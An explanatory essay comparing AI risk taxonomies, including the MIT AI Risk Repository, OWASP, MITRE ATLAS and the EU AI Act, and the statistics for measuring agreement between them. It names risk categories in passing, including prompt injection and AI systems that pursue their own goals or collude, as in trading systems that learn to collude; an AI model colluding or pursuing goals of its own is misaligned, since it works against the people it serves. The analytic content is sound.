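# Do competing AI risk taxonomies agree, and how would we know?

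## What is an AI risk taxonomy, and what would agreement between two of them mean?

An AI risk taxonomy sorts possible or actual harms from artificial intelligence into named categories, sometimes with subcategories. AI companies use taxonomies to decide what to test before they release a model, and regulators use them to decide which systems need rules. People who maintain incident databases use them to count incidents, which are reported events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. At least 74 such taxonomies exist, according to *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). Two taxonomies can agree in one respect and differ in another, which makes it hard to say whether they agree.

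The word "risk" itself has more than one meaning. Slattery and colleagues borrow the Society for Risk Analysis's definition, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and apply it to the development or deployment of AI. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Risk levels*. A plain list of risks is enough under the first definition, but applying the Act's definition requires someone to judge how likely and how severe each one is.

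### What the schemes sort by

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland maintain the AI Risk Repository, a database of 1,725 risks extracted from the 74 frameworks. They sort the risks using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records what caused each risk (a human, an AI system or other), whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by type of hazard or harm, into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues had hoped for a single scheme, but found that lists of specific harms did not fit into categories of cause, and that causes did not fit into categories of harm. The two taxonomies are cross-cutting, meaning that they sort by different principles, so each category of one is spread over several of the other.

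OWASP, a software security community, publishes a Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The list ranks technical weaknesses and is meant for developers and security teams. OWASP (2026), published in August, ranks prompt injection first. In prompt injection, a prompt changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains *MITRE ATLAS*, a public catalogue of how attackers target AI systems or use AI themselves. It sorts attacks by the attacker's aim, called a "tactic", and by the way of reaching that aim, called a "technique".

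The taxonomy of harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes two main distinctions, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). It separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which does not, and it separates harms that have occurred from those that may yet occur. It then divides harms into narrower categories such as financial loss and violations of human rights. CSET has also sorted harms by cause in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, which lists six routes to harm, three intentional and three unintentional.

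The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into legal tiers, which determine what the law requires of the companies that build or use them. The Council of the EU gives social scoring as an example of unacceptable risk, recruitment as high risk, chatbots as limited risk and spam filters as minimal risk.

### One video under every scheme

Suppose a supporter of one candidate uses a general-purpose video generator to make a realistic clip of the rival withdrawing from the race, and posts it two days before the vote to keep the rival's supporters at home. The table shows where each taxonomy places this deepfake.

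| Scheme | Sorts by | Place of the video |
|---|---|---|
| MIT causal taxonomy | Actor, intent and timing | Human, intentional, post-deployment |
| MIT domain taxonomy | Type of hazard or harm | Most likely "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale" |
| OWASP Top 10 | Weakness in an LLM application | No natural place |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack technique | "Generate Deepfakes" |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Tangible or intangible, occurred or possible | Intangible; occurred or possible, depending on what the clip did |
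| EU AI Act | Legal tier of the system | Limited risk, in most cases |

Several of these entries were hard to classify. In the MIT domain taxonomy, the clip could go in at least three subdomains. The disinformation subdomain fits the motive, but its description is about large-scale campaigns, and this is one clip. Another subdomain covers pollution of the information ecosystem, and a third covers fraud and the targeted manipulation of beliefs. Slattery and colleagues give AI-generated disinformation as an example of a risk that is relevant to two domains, and their rule is to file it only in the most relevant one.

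OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* concerns a model that produces false statements which its users then trust. One of its examples is an Air Canada chatbot that misinformed travellers. The clip doesn't fit this category, because the video generator produced what its user wanted, but anyone matching by name would put it there.

MITRE's ATLAS has a technique called *Generate Deepfakes*, which covers synthetic media that mimic a real person. This fits what our video-maker did, but the uses it names, phishing and getting past biometric identity checks, don't fit the video's purpose well. ATLAS also has a category for damage to the wider world, *External Harms*, which mentions the general public. But it covers only attackers who have abused access to a victim's system, and our video-maker didn't break into one.

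The legal tier is the easiest label to misread. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so one person's use of a general video generator does not move it up a tier. A system intended to influence an election or how people vote is high-risk if people are directly exposed to its output, as they would be with a chatbot that a party builds to win over voters. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude from this category tools that only generate political advertising for a party to review and deliver, and refer to the Act's transparency rules instead. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that those rules have been in force since 2 August 2026. The duties for high-risk election systems start only on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

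According to the European Commission's guidelines (2026), the transparency rules require anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose it, but only if they are acting professionally. A campaign consultancy would therefore have to label our clip, but a private citizen might not. The Commission still treats election manipulation as illegitimate, but leaves it to other laws, including the Political Advertising Regulation and the Digital Services Act.

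### Which of these differences are disagreements?

A simple test is whether all the labels can be true at once. The clip can be the intentional work of a human, an intangible harm, an instance of the deepfake technique and the output of a limited-risk system, with no contradiction anywhere. Most of the table is of this sort. Sidhu and colleagues reach a similar view of incident records: several taxonomies can be useful together because they address different aspects of an event. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, works on this principle. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes the CSET and MIT schemes and a third, Goals, Methods, and Failures, which covers the technical causes of an incident. (In practice nobody has applied any of them to the whole archive.)

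Other differences are harder to reconcile. If the platform deletes the clip before any voter sees it, the event still counts as an incident under the AI Incident Database's definition, which includes near-harm events. It doesn't count under the definition used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which requires harm that has actually happened. The two definitions therefore conflict on the same question of whether an incident occurred. Sidhu and colleagues regard this kind of conflict as the more serious one, since a definition can determine who must report what to whom.

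People can also disagree about where a category within a single law ends. The Commission's draft guidelines keep voter research out of the high-risk tier if its sole function is to inform. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), European Partnership for Democracy objects that this research often feeds directly into voter targeting, and wants it in the tier whenever it does. A company's legal duties depend on which boundary is adopted, and the final guidelines are not due until the end of 2026.

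OWASP's omission of the clip is a borderline case of disagreement. It doesn't contradict another taxonomy, since the list is about software flaws. But security teams use the list as a coverage checklist, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and a team that used only this list would not be prompted to consider elections.

### The same name, or the same thing?

Comparing taxonomies by their category names can lead to two errors, which psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that categories with the same name cover the same risks, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that categories with different names cover different ones.

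"Privacy" is the standard example of a jingle. Slattery and colleagues point out that in one framework it refers to a model leaking sensitive information from its training data, and in another to freedom from government surveillance. A developer can reduce leakage by cleaning the data or filtering the model's output, but neither step stops a government from watching its citizens with a system that works as intended. The MIT domain taxonomy puts leakage under "Privacy & security" and malicious surveillance under "Malicious actors & misuse", in the same subdomain as our deepfake. "Misinformation" is a partial jingle. OWASP's category resembles the MIT subdomain for falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, but MIT's "Misinformation" domain also includes the loss of a shared reality.

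MITRE's own catalogues contain a jangle, in which different names cover much the same thing. Besides ATLAS, MITRE runs ATT&CK, an older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general. Its ATT&CK entry *Generate Content* (2026) describes a technique for producing fake audio-visual material. This overlaps heavily with "Generate Deepfakes" in ATLAS, although the ATT&CK entry also covers manual editing. Counting matching names would miss that overlap and would treat the two "privacy" categories as agreeing when they do not.

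### Four senses of agreement

Picture a fixed list of a hundred AI risks and two taxonomies to compare.

A taxonomy's coverage is the share of items on the list that it has a place for, however it arranges those places. Two taxonomies agree on coverage if both have a place for the same items.

Two taxonomies agree on boundaries if they group the items in the same way. ATLAS and the MIT domain taxonomy both cover impersonation by deepfake, but ATLAS treats a fake executive who requests a bank transfer and a fake candidate who withdraws from a race as one technique. In the MIT taxonomy, the executive belongs under fraud and the candidate probably under disinformation. A crosswalk, which is a table that maps the categories of one scheme to those of another, often reveals such differences. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) maps leakage of personal data to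 seven outside frameworks, and rates the match as exact in four, close in two and narrow in the EU AI Act. By this mapping, all seven cover the risk, but three define its boundaries differently. The ratings are themselves judgments, and "exact" is arguably generous for the MIT subdomain, which also includes systems that correctly infer private facts nobody leaked.

Agreement on labels is agreement between the people who sort items into categories. Two coders might separately apply the same scheme to the same hundred items, and they agree on an item when they put it in the same category. The three candidate categories for our deepfake suggest that even careful coders might disagree. When the coders use two different schemes, a mismatch may come from the schemes or from the coders, so one has to measure the coders' own consistency before attributing the mismatch to the schemes.

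Last, two taxonomies may agree on priorities, meaning which categories deserve attention first. Taxonomies can cover much the same risks and still rank them differently, as OWASP's two latest editions do. The 2026 list kept all ten categories of the 2025 list but changed the rank of eight, as Real Python notes. Excessive agency, the danger of giving a model too much power to act, rose from sixth to third, and improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth. One category was also renamed and broadened, which changed its boundary. OWASP had meanwhile begun to check its experts' opinions against thousands of real incidents, according to its 2026 announcement (OWASP, 2026). The MIT repository cannot be compared with OWASP's ranking because it does not record how likely or how severe any risk is.

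Agreement in one sense is therefore poor evidence of agreement in another. Agreement on coverage depends only on which risks the categories include as a whole, while agreement on boundaries depends on how the categories divide those risks. Agreement on labels depends on whether the written definitions are clear enough to classify real cases, and agreement on priorities depends on facts and values that no set of categories contains.

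### Reliability, validity and usefulness

Three properties help show whether agreement between taxonomies is worth having. Inter-rater reliability is how far people who label the same items independently give the same labels. Construct validity is whether a category captures the thing it is named after. Usefulness is whether a taxonomy helps its users make better decisions, especially about mitigation, which means making a harm less likely or less severe.

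Coders can apply a category with high reliability even if the category is worthless. If they applied "misinformation" to every incident whose press report contained that word, they would agree almost perfectly, but the count would only measure how often journalists used the word.

A sound distinction can also produce unreliable labels. Whether the maker of a clip meant to deceive or to joke matters a good deal, but a short news report may offer no evidence either way, so coders have to guess. The distinction is still sound, but a count of deliberate deceptions can be no more accurate than those guesses. The paper presenting the MIT taxonomies does not show how reliably outsiders can apply them. A single reviewer coded each risk, with team discussion where needed, and Slattery and colleagues say they have not formally tested whether independent users can categorise new risks consistently.

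Coders would readily agree that "post-deployment" is the correct label for our deepfake, but an election official couldn't work out what to do from it. A vaguer checklist might be more useful if it led a video company to think about impersonated candidates at all, however the staff then classified the risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that most taxonomies only list risks and so amount to glossaries. They work for an auditing firm, Eticas, and have an interest in saying so, but their example is fair. When they test a model for leaks of personal data, they give the worst severity score at a leak rate of 60% if the model repeats what a user typed in, but at 30% if it repeats what it memorised in training, because the person affected had no way of knowing. Two auditors could agree on the category "leakage of personal data" and still grade the same 40% leak rate differently if only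 one of them drew that distinction.

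## How can agreement be put into numbers?

Measuring agreement between taxonomies requires different statistics from measuring agreement between people. When two people label the same incidents using one taxonomy, they choose from the same category names, so one can count how often their choices match. Two taxonomies usually have different category names, so one has to check whether they group the same risks together.

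### Two people, one taxonomy

Suppose Ana and Ben read the same 100 incident reports. Each of them labels every report "misuse", if a person used an AI system to do harm, or "malfunction", if the system itself went wrong.

| | Ben: misuse | Ben: malfunction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: misuse | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Ana: malfunction | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Ana and Ben agree on 70 incidents, but they would have agreed on many of those by labelling at random. Artstein and Poesio explain in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that how many depends on the number of categories. People who pick at random from equally likely categories will match half the time with two categories, a third of the time with three, and about 4% of the time with the 24 subdomains of the MIT domain taxonomy. Agreement of 70% would therefore be far more impressive with that taxonomy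 than it is for Ana and Ben.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two people would agree if they chose labels independently, each using every label as often as they do now. Ana says "misuse" 60% of the time and Ben 50%, so both would say it for 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of incidents. Both would say "malfunction" for 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, which means Ana and Ben achieved 40% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

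The table's totals show that Ana used "misuse" ten more times than Ben did, so they could have agreed on at most 90 incidents, and their kappa could have been at most 0.80. If Ana has a lower threshold for calling something misuse, a clearer definition might fix the problem, but it would help less if they were both guessing.

Measures of agreement work only if coders label cases independently. Artstein and Poesio note that if coders discuss cases before labelling them, their data can't be used to measure whether other people would reach the same result. They summarise the advice of the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, who recommends that at least three coders work separately, following fixed written instructions.

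### Why 90% agreement can score worse than 70%

Now suppose that Ana and Ben label another 100 incidents, nearly all of which are misuse.

| | Ben: misuse | Ben: malfunction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: misuse | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Ana: malfunction | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

They now agree on 90 incidents instead of 70. But two people who each choose "misuse" 93% of the time would agree on about 87% of incidents by chance (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, down from 0.40. When one category is very common, kappa can be low even though raw agreement is high, which is known as the prevalence problem.

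*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary eye specialists who examined dogs before breeding. They agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes, almost all of them fit for breeding, but their kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common but kept the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

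Artstein and Poesio argue that this isn't a defect in kappa, because reliability is the ability to tell categories apart, and someone who labels everything "misuse" will agree with others most of the time without telling anything apart. In the second table, Ben confirmed only two of the seven malfunctions Ana found.

 

That is a poor record, and the 90% figure hides it. I find their defence persuasive for AI incidents, where a rare category may be the one people most want to detect.

 

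Kappa can also be high on lopsided data. The same two examiners agreed on 57 of 58 right eyes, nearly all of them also fit for breeding, and their kappa was 0.91. Each disagreement lowers kappa more when the data are lopsided, so kappas from collections with different mixes of incidents are hard to compare.

Kowalska and colleagues suggest reporting agreement on each category separately. For "malfunction", this is twice the number of incidents that both people put there, divided by the total number of times the two of them used the label. Ana and Ben score 4/14, or 29%, for "malfunction" and 176/186, or 95%, for "misuse". Another remedy is the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, which is twice the observed agreement minus 1. It gives Ana and Ben a high score of 0.80, but with two categories it is only raw agreement on a different scale, so it can be high by chance, which is the problem kappa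 was meant to solve.

### Ordered categories, missing labels and multiple labels

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. That makes sense for categories with no order, such as "misuse" and "malfunction", but not for severity ratings, where confusing low with high is worse than confusing low with medium. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty that grows with the distance between the two ratings. In the common quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the number of steps, so a two-step disagreement gets four times the penalty of a one-step disagreement.

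Suppose two pairs of raters sort 100 incidents into low, medium and high severity. Each rater uses the three levels 40, 20 and 40 times, and each pair disagrees on 20 incidents, so ordinary kappa is 0.69 for both pairs. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.88 for the pair whose disagreements are all between neighbouring levels, and 0.50 for the pair whose disagreements are all between low and high.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) uses this measure for harm severity and for the risk tiers of the EU AI Act. The tracker uses language models to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The measure suits severity well but suits the legal tiers less well. Because it squares the number of steps between tiers, it treats mistaking minimal risk for limited risk as equal to mistaking limited risk for high risk, although a company's legal duties grow far more between limited and high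 risk.

Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters and copes with missing labels, which is useful when volunteers each label only part of an archive. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha calculates expected disagreement from everyone's pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa takes into account how often each person used each label. The difference is usually small. On the first 100 incidents, Ana and Ben's alpha is also about 0.40. Researchers can also set the distance between any two labels, so alpha works for ordered categories and for sets of labels. Artstein and Poesio warn that different distances give different alphas for the same data.

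When an incident can have several labels, a simpler option is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number of different labels they used between them. If Ana labels an incident "fraud", "privacy" and "misinformation" and Ben labels it "fraud" and "privacy", they share two labels out of three, for a score of 0.67.

An overall score can either average these scores across incidents or pool all the labels first. Suppose Ana and Ben give one incident the same single label, and on another they share one label out of five. Averaging the two scores, 1 and 0.2, gives 0.6. Pooling the labels gives two shared out of six, or 0.33. The pooled result is lower because incidents with many labels carry more weight.

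The Jaccard index leaves out labels that neither annotator used and does not correct for chance. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) therefore also report kappa in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, which labels how organisations respond to AI incidents. They treat each of 32 subcategories as a separate yes-or-no question. Their two annotators scored 0.66 on the pooled Jaccard index and 0.76 on pooled kappa, so a reader who compared one study's Jaccard index with another's kappa could see a difference where none existed.

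### Two taxonomies, one list of risks

The table below sorts eight risks in three ways.

| Risk | By cause | By detailed cause | By who is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-clone fraud | Misuse | Deception | Individuals |
| Fake election video | Misuse | Deception | Society |
| Password theft | Misuse | Hacking | Individuals |
| Attack on a power grid | Misuse | Hacking | Society |
| Wrong medical advice | Malfunction | Malfunction | Individuals |
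| Driverless car crash | Malfunction | Malfunction | Individuals |
| Market crash set off by trading software | Malfunction | Malfunction | Society |
| Blackout from a faulty grid controller | Malfunction | Malfunction | Society |

To compare two schemes, one first builds a contingency table, which counts how many items fall into each combination of categories. Here are the counts for the cause scheme against each of the others:

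| | Deception | Hacking | Malfunction | Individuals | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Malfunction | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The detailed scheme differs from the coarser one only in splitting "misuse" into "deception" and "hacking", so a simple crosswalk can translate the detailed labels into the coarser ones. Translating the other way requires more information, because "misuse" could mean either.

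Conditional entropy measures how much information about an item's category in one scheme is still missing when its category in the other is known. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The calculation finds the remaining uncertainty for each category in the starting scheme, then averages it over all the items. The detailed cause determines the cause, so 0 bits are missing in that direction. In the other direction, 1 bit is missing for each of the four misuse risks and none for the four malfunctions, an average of 0.5 bits.

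The scheme based on who is hurt splits each cause evenly. A misuse risk is equally likely to hurt individuals or society, and a risk that hurts either group is equally likely to come from misuse or malfunction. Translating between the two schemes therefore loses 1 bit in each direction. No crosswalk can recover that information, so someone would have to go back and classify each risk again.

Meila (2007), in *Comparing clusterings*, adds the information lost and gained to get a single distance, the variation of information. It is 0.5 bits for the two cause schemes and 2 bits for the cross-cutting pair. The distance doesn't show which direction translation works in, which anyone building a crosswalk needs to know.

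The adjusted Rand index takes a different approach and looks at pairs of risks. Eight risks make 28 pairs. The cause scheme keeps 12 of them together, the detailed scheme keeps 8 together, and all 8 are also together in the cause scheme. As Gates (2025), in *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity*, sets out, the index corrects for chance in much the same way as kappa:

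adjusted Rand index = (pairs together in both − pairs expected by chance) / (average number of pairs together in each scheme − pairs expected by chance)

We would expect 12 × 8 / 28 = 3.4 pairs to be together in both schemes by chance, so the index is (8 − 3.4) / (10 − 3.4), or about 0.70. The cause scheme and the scheme based on who is hurt each keep 12 pairs together but have only 4 in common, fewer than the 5.1 expected by chance, which gives −0.17. Two schemes with a negative score can both be right, since a voice-clone fraud, for example, is both misuse and a harm to an individual.

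A score of 0.70 also doesn't show that one cause scheme translates perfectly into the other, since the index is the same in both directions. Conditional entropy, however, makes very fine schemes look too good. A scheme with a separate category for each of the eight risks would translate into any other scheme with 0 bits missing, although it groups nothing. Its adjusted Rand index against the cause scheme would be 0. For this kind of reason, *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison* recommends correcting information measures for chance, especially when there are few items relative to the number of categories, as when sorting ten incidents into 24 subdomains.

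Gates explains that large categories dominate measures that count pairs, while information measures are more sensitive to small ones. Suppose one scheme sorts 100 risks into a category of 90 and a category of 10. If another scheme splits the small category in half, the adjusted Rand index is still 0.98, but if it splits the large one in half, the index falls to 0.27. The missing information is 0.1 bits in the first case and 0.9 bits in the second. A taxonomy could therefore completely redraw a small category of catastrophic risks and barely change its adjusted Rand index. Neither measure accounts for how serious the risks are.

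Both measures also require every risk to have exactly one category in each taxonomy, and real taxonomies often don't meet this requirement. OWASP's list, for example, had no natural place for the election deepfake. A researcher could drop such items or put them all into a "no place" category, and the choice can change the score.

Mistakes in sorting the risks can also make a perfect translation between schemes look faulty. If someone files just one of the eight risks, wrong medical advice, under "deception" in the detailed scheme, the information missing when translating back to the cause scheme rises from 0 to 0.34 bits.

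### How many incidents are enough?

Suppose two people agree on 7 incidents out of 10. Their agreement in the sample is 70%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range of true rates that fit a sample, runs from about 40% to 89%, so their true agreement could be rather poor or very good. With 70 matches out of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%, and with 700 out of 1,000, to between 67% and 73%.

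MIT's pilot study tested agreement on ten incidents, so changing a single label moved some of its scores by 0.10. The researchers sensibly treat differences of one or two incidents as noise. Ten incidents are also too few for weighted kappa, according to Cicchetti and Fleiss. Their paper, *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal*, puts the minimum at between 20 and 100 cases, depending on how many points the scale has.

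Even with 100 incidents, an estimate of kappa is quite uncertain. For Ana and Ben's first set, where kappa was 0.40, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.58. For their lopsided set, where kappa was 0.23, the interval is wider, about −0.09 to 0.56, because so few of the incidents involve a malfunction. A study of a rare category needs enough examples of that category, which a large total doesn't guarantee.

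The choice of incidents also affects the agreement rate. MIT took one from each of its seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. This ensured that every domain appeared, but the resulting rate is not an estimate for the whole archive, where some domains are much more common than others.

### What counts as good agreement?

Many researchers describe kappa using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, agreement is "poor" below 0, "slight" from 0 to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that.

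Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists judged how likely it was that patients had multiple sclerosis. The neurologists gave the same answer for 43% of the patients in Winnipeg, with a kappa of about 0.21, on the border between "slight" and "fair". Nearly fifty years later, both MIT and Popchanovska and colleagues use the scale for AI incidents.

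Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art", and standards differ between fields. They report that content analysts have generally wanted a score above 0.80 and allowed only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80. Krippendorff, who proposed those limits, later described even 0.80 as "a pretty low standard". A kappa of 0.70 that counts as "substantial" on one scale would therefore support only tentative conclusions in content analysis.

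The prevalence problem makes the labels even harder to defend. The examiners' agreement on left eyes was "slight" in the real data and "substantial" in the rebalanced data, although both had the same seven disagreements. The scale gives researchers a shared vocabulary, and a higher kappa on the same set of incidents is still evidence of closer agreement. But the word "substantial" adds no information to the kappa value and can make a small study sound more conclusive than it is.

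What counts as good agreement depends on how the labels will be used, as the University of York's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* points out. Someone tracking yearly trends can tolerate a fair number of errors if their rate and direction stay steady, since the trend may still be visible. A regulator who relies on one label to decide whether a company has legal duties can't average the errors away, and needs to know how often people disagree about whether that label applies.

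## Do the taxonomies cover the same risks?

The taxonomies only partly cover the same risks. Slattery and colleagues found that the average AI risk taxonomy covers about a third of the types of risk named across the field. In their data, two taxonomies picked at random overlap only slightly more than they would by chance. Taxonomies written for the same purpose can agree much more. All these figures depend on the list of risks used for the comparison.

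### How the MIT researchers built their list

The AI Risk Repository began with a search of academic databases and preprint servers in April 2024. This search, along with citation searches and suggestions from experts, produced 17,288 articles. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and moved the articles most likely to be relevant to the top. They planned to stop once they had met four conditions, including finding four papers they already knew were important. The fourth paper was still several thousand places down the queue, so they switched to a different model and found it within two records. They left 9,343 articles unscreened, read 91 in full and kept 43. People have since recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74.

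The researchers kept only documents in English that proposed a broad classification of their own. They left out any that dealt with a single sector, place or kind of risk, so a taxonomy of risks from medical AI would not qualify.

They then copied out every category and subcategory, as close to word for word as they could, which gave 1,725 entries. Many of these overlap, so the number of distinct risks is smaller. Ten frameworks that each list privacy contribute ten entries, and a framework that lists "leaking sensitive information" under "privacy" contributes two.

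The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, which involves taking an existing taxonomy, sorting some of the data with it, changing it to accommodate whatever doesn't fit, and repeating. The causal taxonomy started as Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 scheme, which classifies the ways an AI system might become dangerous by timing and cause. The coders found "cause" too broad to apply because a person's intentions and the timing also seemed to be causes. They replaced it with the entity that acted.

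The domain taxonomy started as a six-area taxonomy of language-model risks from 2022 by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind. One researcher tried to sort 100 entries with it. Those that didn't fit were most often about failures and security weaknesses in the AI systems themselves, so the team added a seventh area for failures and a subcategory for security. They added AI welfare after another 100 entries. After the researcher had sorted the remaining 577, the team separated AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that only have dangerous capabilities.

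### What the frameworks cover

Two of the 74 documents contained no risks that the team could sort. The other 72 cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, ranging from 1 to 20. The table lists some of the most and least common subdomains and how many frameworks include each.

| Subdomain | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
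| Compromise of privacy | 56% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 56% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 49% |
| Environmental harm | 38% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% |

More than a third of frameworks leave out even the most common subdomain. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, as when trading or pricing systems learn to collude. Only two frameworks include AI welfare, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer.

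The causal taxonomy shows a different imbalance. The frameworks place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it, while the rest span both stages or have no clear timing. Slattery and colleagues worry that attention to deployed systems could hide threats that arise during development. They accept that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, which they did not study.

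It is easy to read too much into the 13% figure, because it counts entries and so gives long lists more weight. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine frameworks added in April 2025 contributed about 600 entries, roughly a third of today's total. About six in ten frameworks mention at least one risk from before deployment, but they list fewer risks from that stage.

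### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose two frameworks each covered 8 of the 24 subdomains, chosen at random. Each subdomain in the first would have a one-in-three chance of also being in the second, so the frameworks would share about 2.7 on average. Together they would cover about 13.3, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.2 (2.7 / 13.3). An overlap of that size is therefore not evidence that two groups of authors see the same dangers.

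The coverage table that Slattery and colleagues publish marks every framework's subdomains, so one can compare real pairs with this baseline. The table below uses five frameworks:

- the Weidinger taxonomy of language-model risks
- the 2024 profile of generative AI risks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- the 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee for cybersecurity
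- *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Hendrycks and colleagues (2023)
- a 2022 survey of AI's possible long-term impacts by Clarke and Whittlestone

| Pair | Subdomains in each | Shared | Expected by chance | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and Weidinger | 10 and 13 | 9 | 5.4 | 0.64 |
| Hendrycks and Clarke | 6 and 9 | 6 | 2.3 | 0.67 |
| NIST and TC260 | 10 and 15 | 7 | 6.3 | 0.39 |
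| NIST and Hendrycks | 10 and 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.14 |
| NIST and Clarke | 10 and 9 | 2 | 3.8 | 0.12 |

NIST and Weidinger both deal with systems that generate content, and nine of NIST's ten subdomains are also in Weidinger's taxonomy. Hendrycks and Clarke both deal with large-scale or long-term dangers, and the Clarke survey covers everything in the Hendrycks overview. The two groups overlap less than would be expected by chance. NIST shares only two subdomains with either long-term framework: large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and cyberattacks and weapons.

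These pairs are hand-picked, but the full set is consistent with them. On average, two frameworks share about 3.4 subdomains, while lists of the same lengths would share about 3.0 by chance. If every author were drawing on one common core of risks, the gap would be much larger. More likely, several communities each have their own core, so high overlap within communities and low overlap between them nearly cancel out in the average.

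How much the American (NIST) and Chinese (TC260) frameworks overlap also depends on the level of detail. Both have at least one entry in each of the seven domains, so they overlap completely at that level. But they share only 39% of the subdomains that either one covers (a Jaccard index of 0.39), barely more than the 33% expected by chance for lists of those lengths. Across the whole collection, the average framework likewise covers 67% of the domains but only a third of the subdomains.

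### Problems with the yardstick

Coverage is measured against a reference list, which here is itself a taxonomy. Dividing the risks in that list differently would change the scores, even if the frameworks being scored stayed the same. For example, a 2023 survey of AI alignment by Ji and colleagues covers 3 of the 24 subdomains, or 13%. Two of the three are AI systems with their own goals and AI systems with dangerous capabilities, which the MIT team originally treated as one subdomain. If the team had kept them together, the survey would cover 2 of 23, or 9%.

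The team's rule of one subdomain per entry lowers the scores further. A framework with five broad entries can cover at most five subdomains. If one of those entries is AI-generated disinformation, it counts as either misinformation or misuse, and the framework appears to have a gap in the other. The team also set aside some entries that were too vague to sort, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". Some of the apparent gaps therefore come from broad wording, which is a real difference from a more detailed framework but doesn't mean a risk was overlooked.

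The MIT taxonomy, which serves as the reference list, also has gaps. One of the 74 documents, by Coghlan and Parker, is about harm to animals. The taxonomy has no subdomain for that, so the team filed it all under environmental harm, a subdomain described in terms of energy, materials and carbon emissions. The coverage table therefore can't show how many of the other frameworks leave animals out. A company that used the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews, as Slattery and colleagues recommend, would have no prompt to consider whether a farm robot might injure livestock.

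The 7% figure for multi-agent risks may also be too low. When the team finished sorting the first collection, it had 23 subdomains, none of them for multi-agent risks. All five frameworks now credited with covering these risks are among the last 14 added to the Repository. Earlier frameworks may not have covered them, which would be unsurprising before AI agents became common. But some may have, and the figure would leave them out unless someone re-sorted the older entries.

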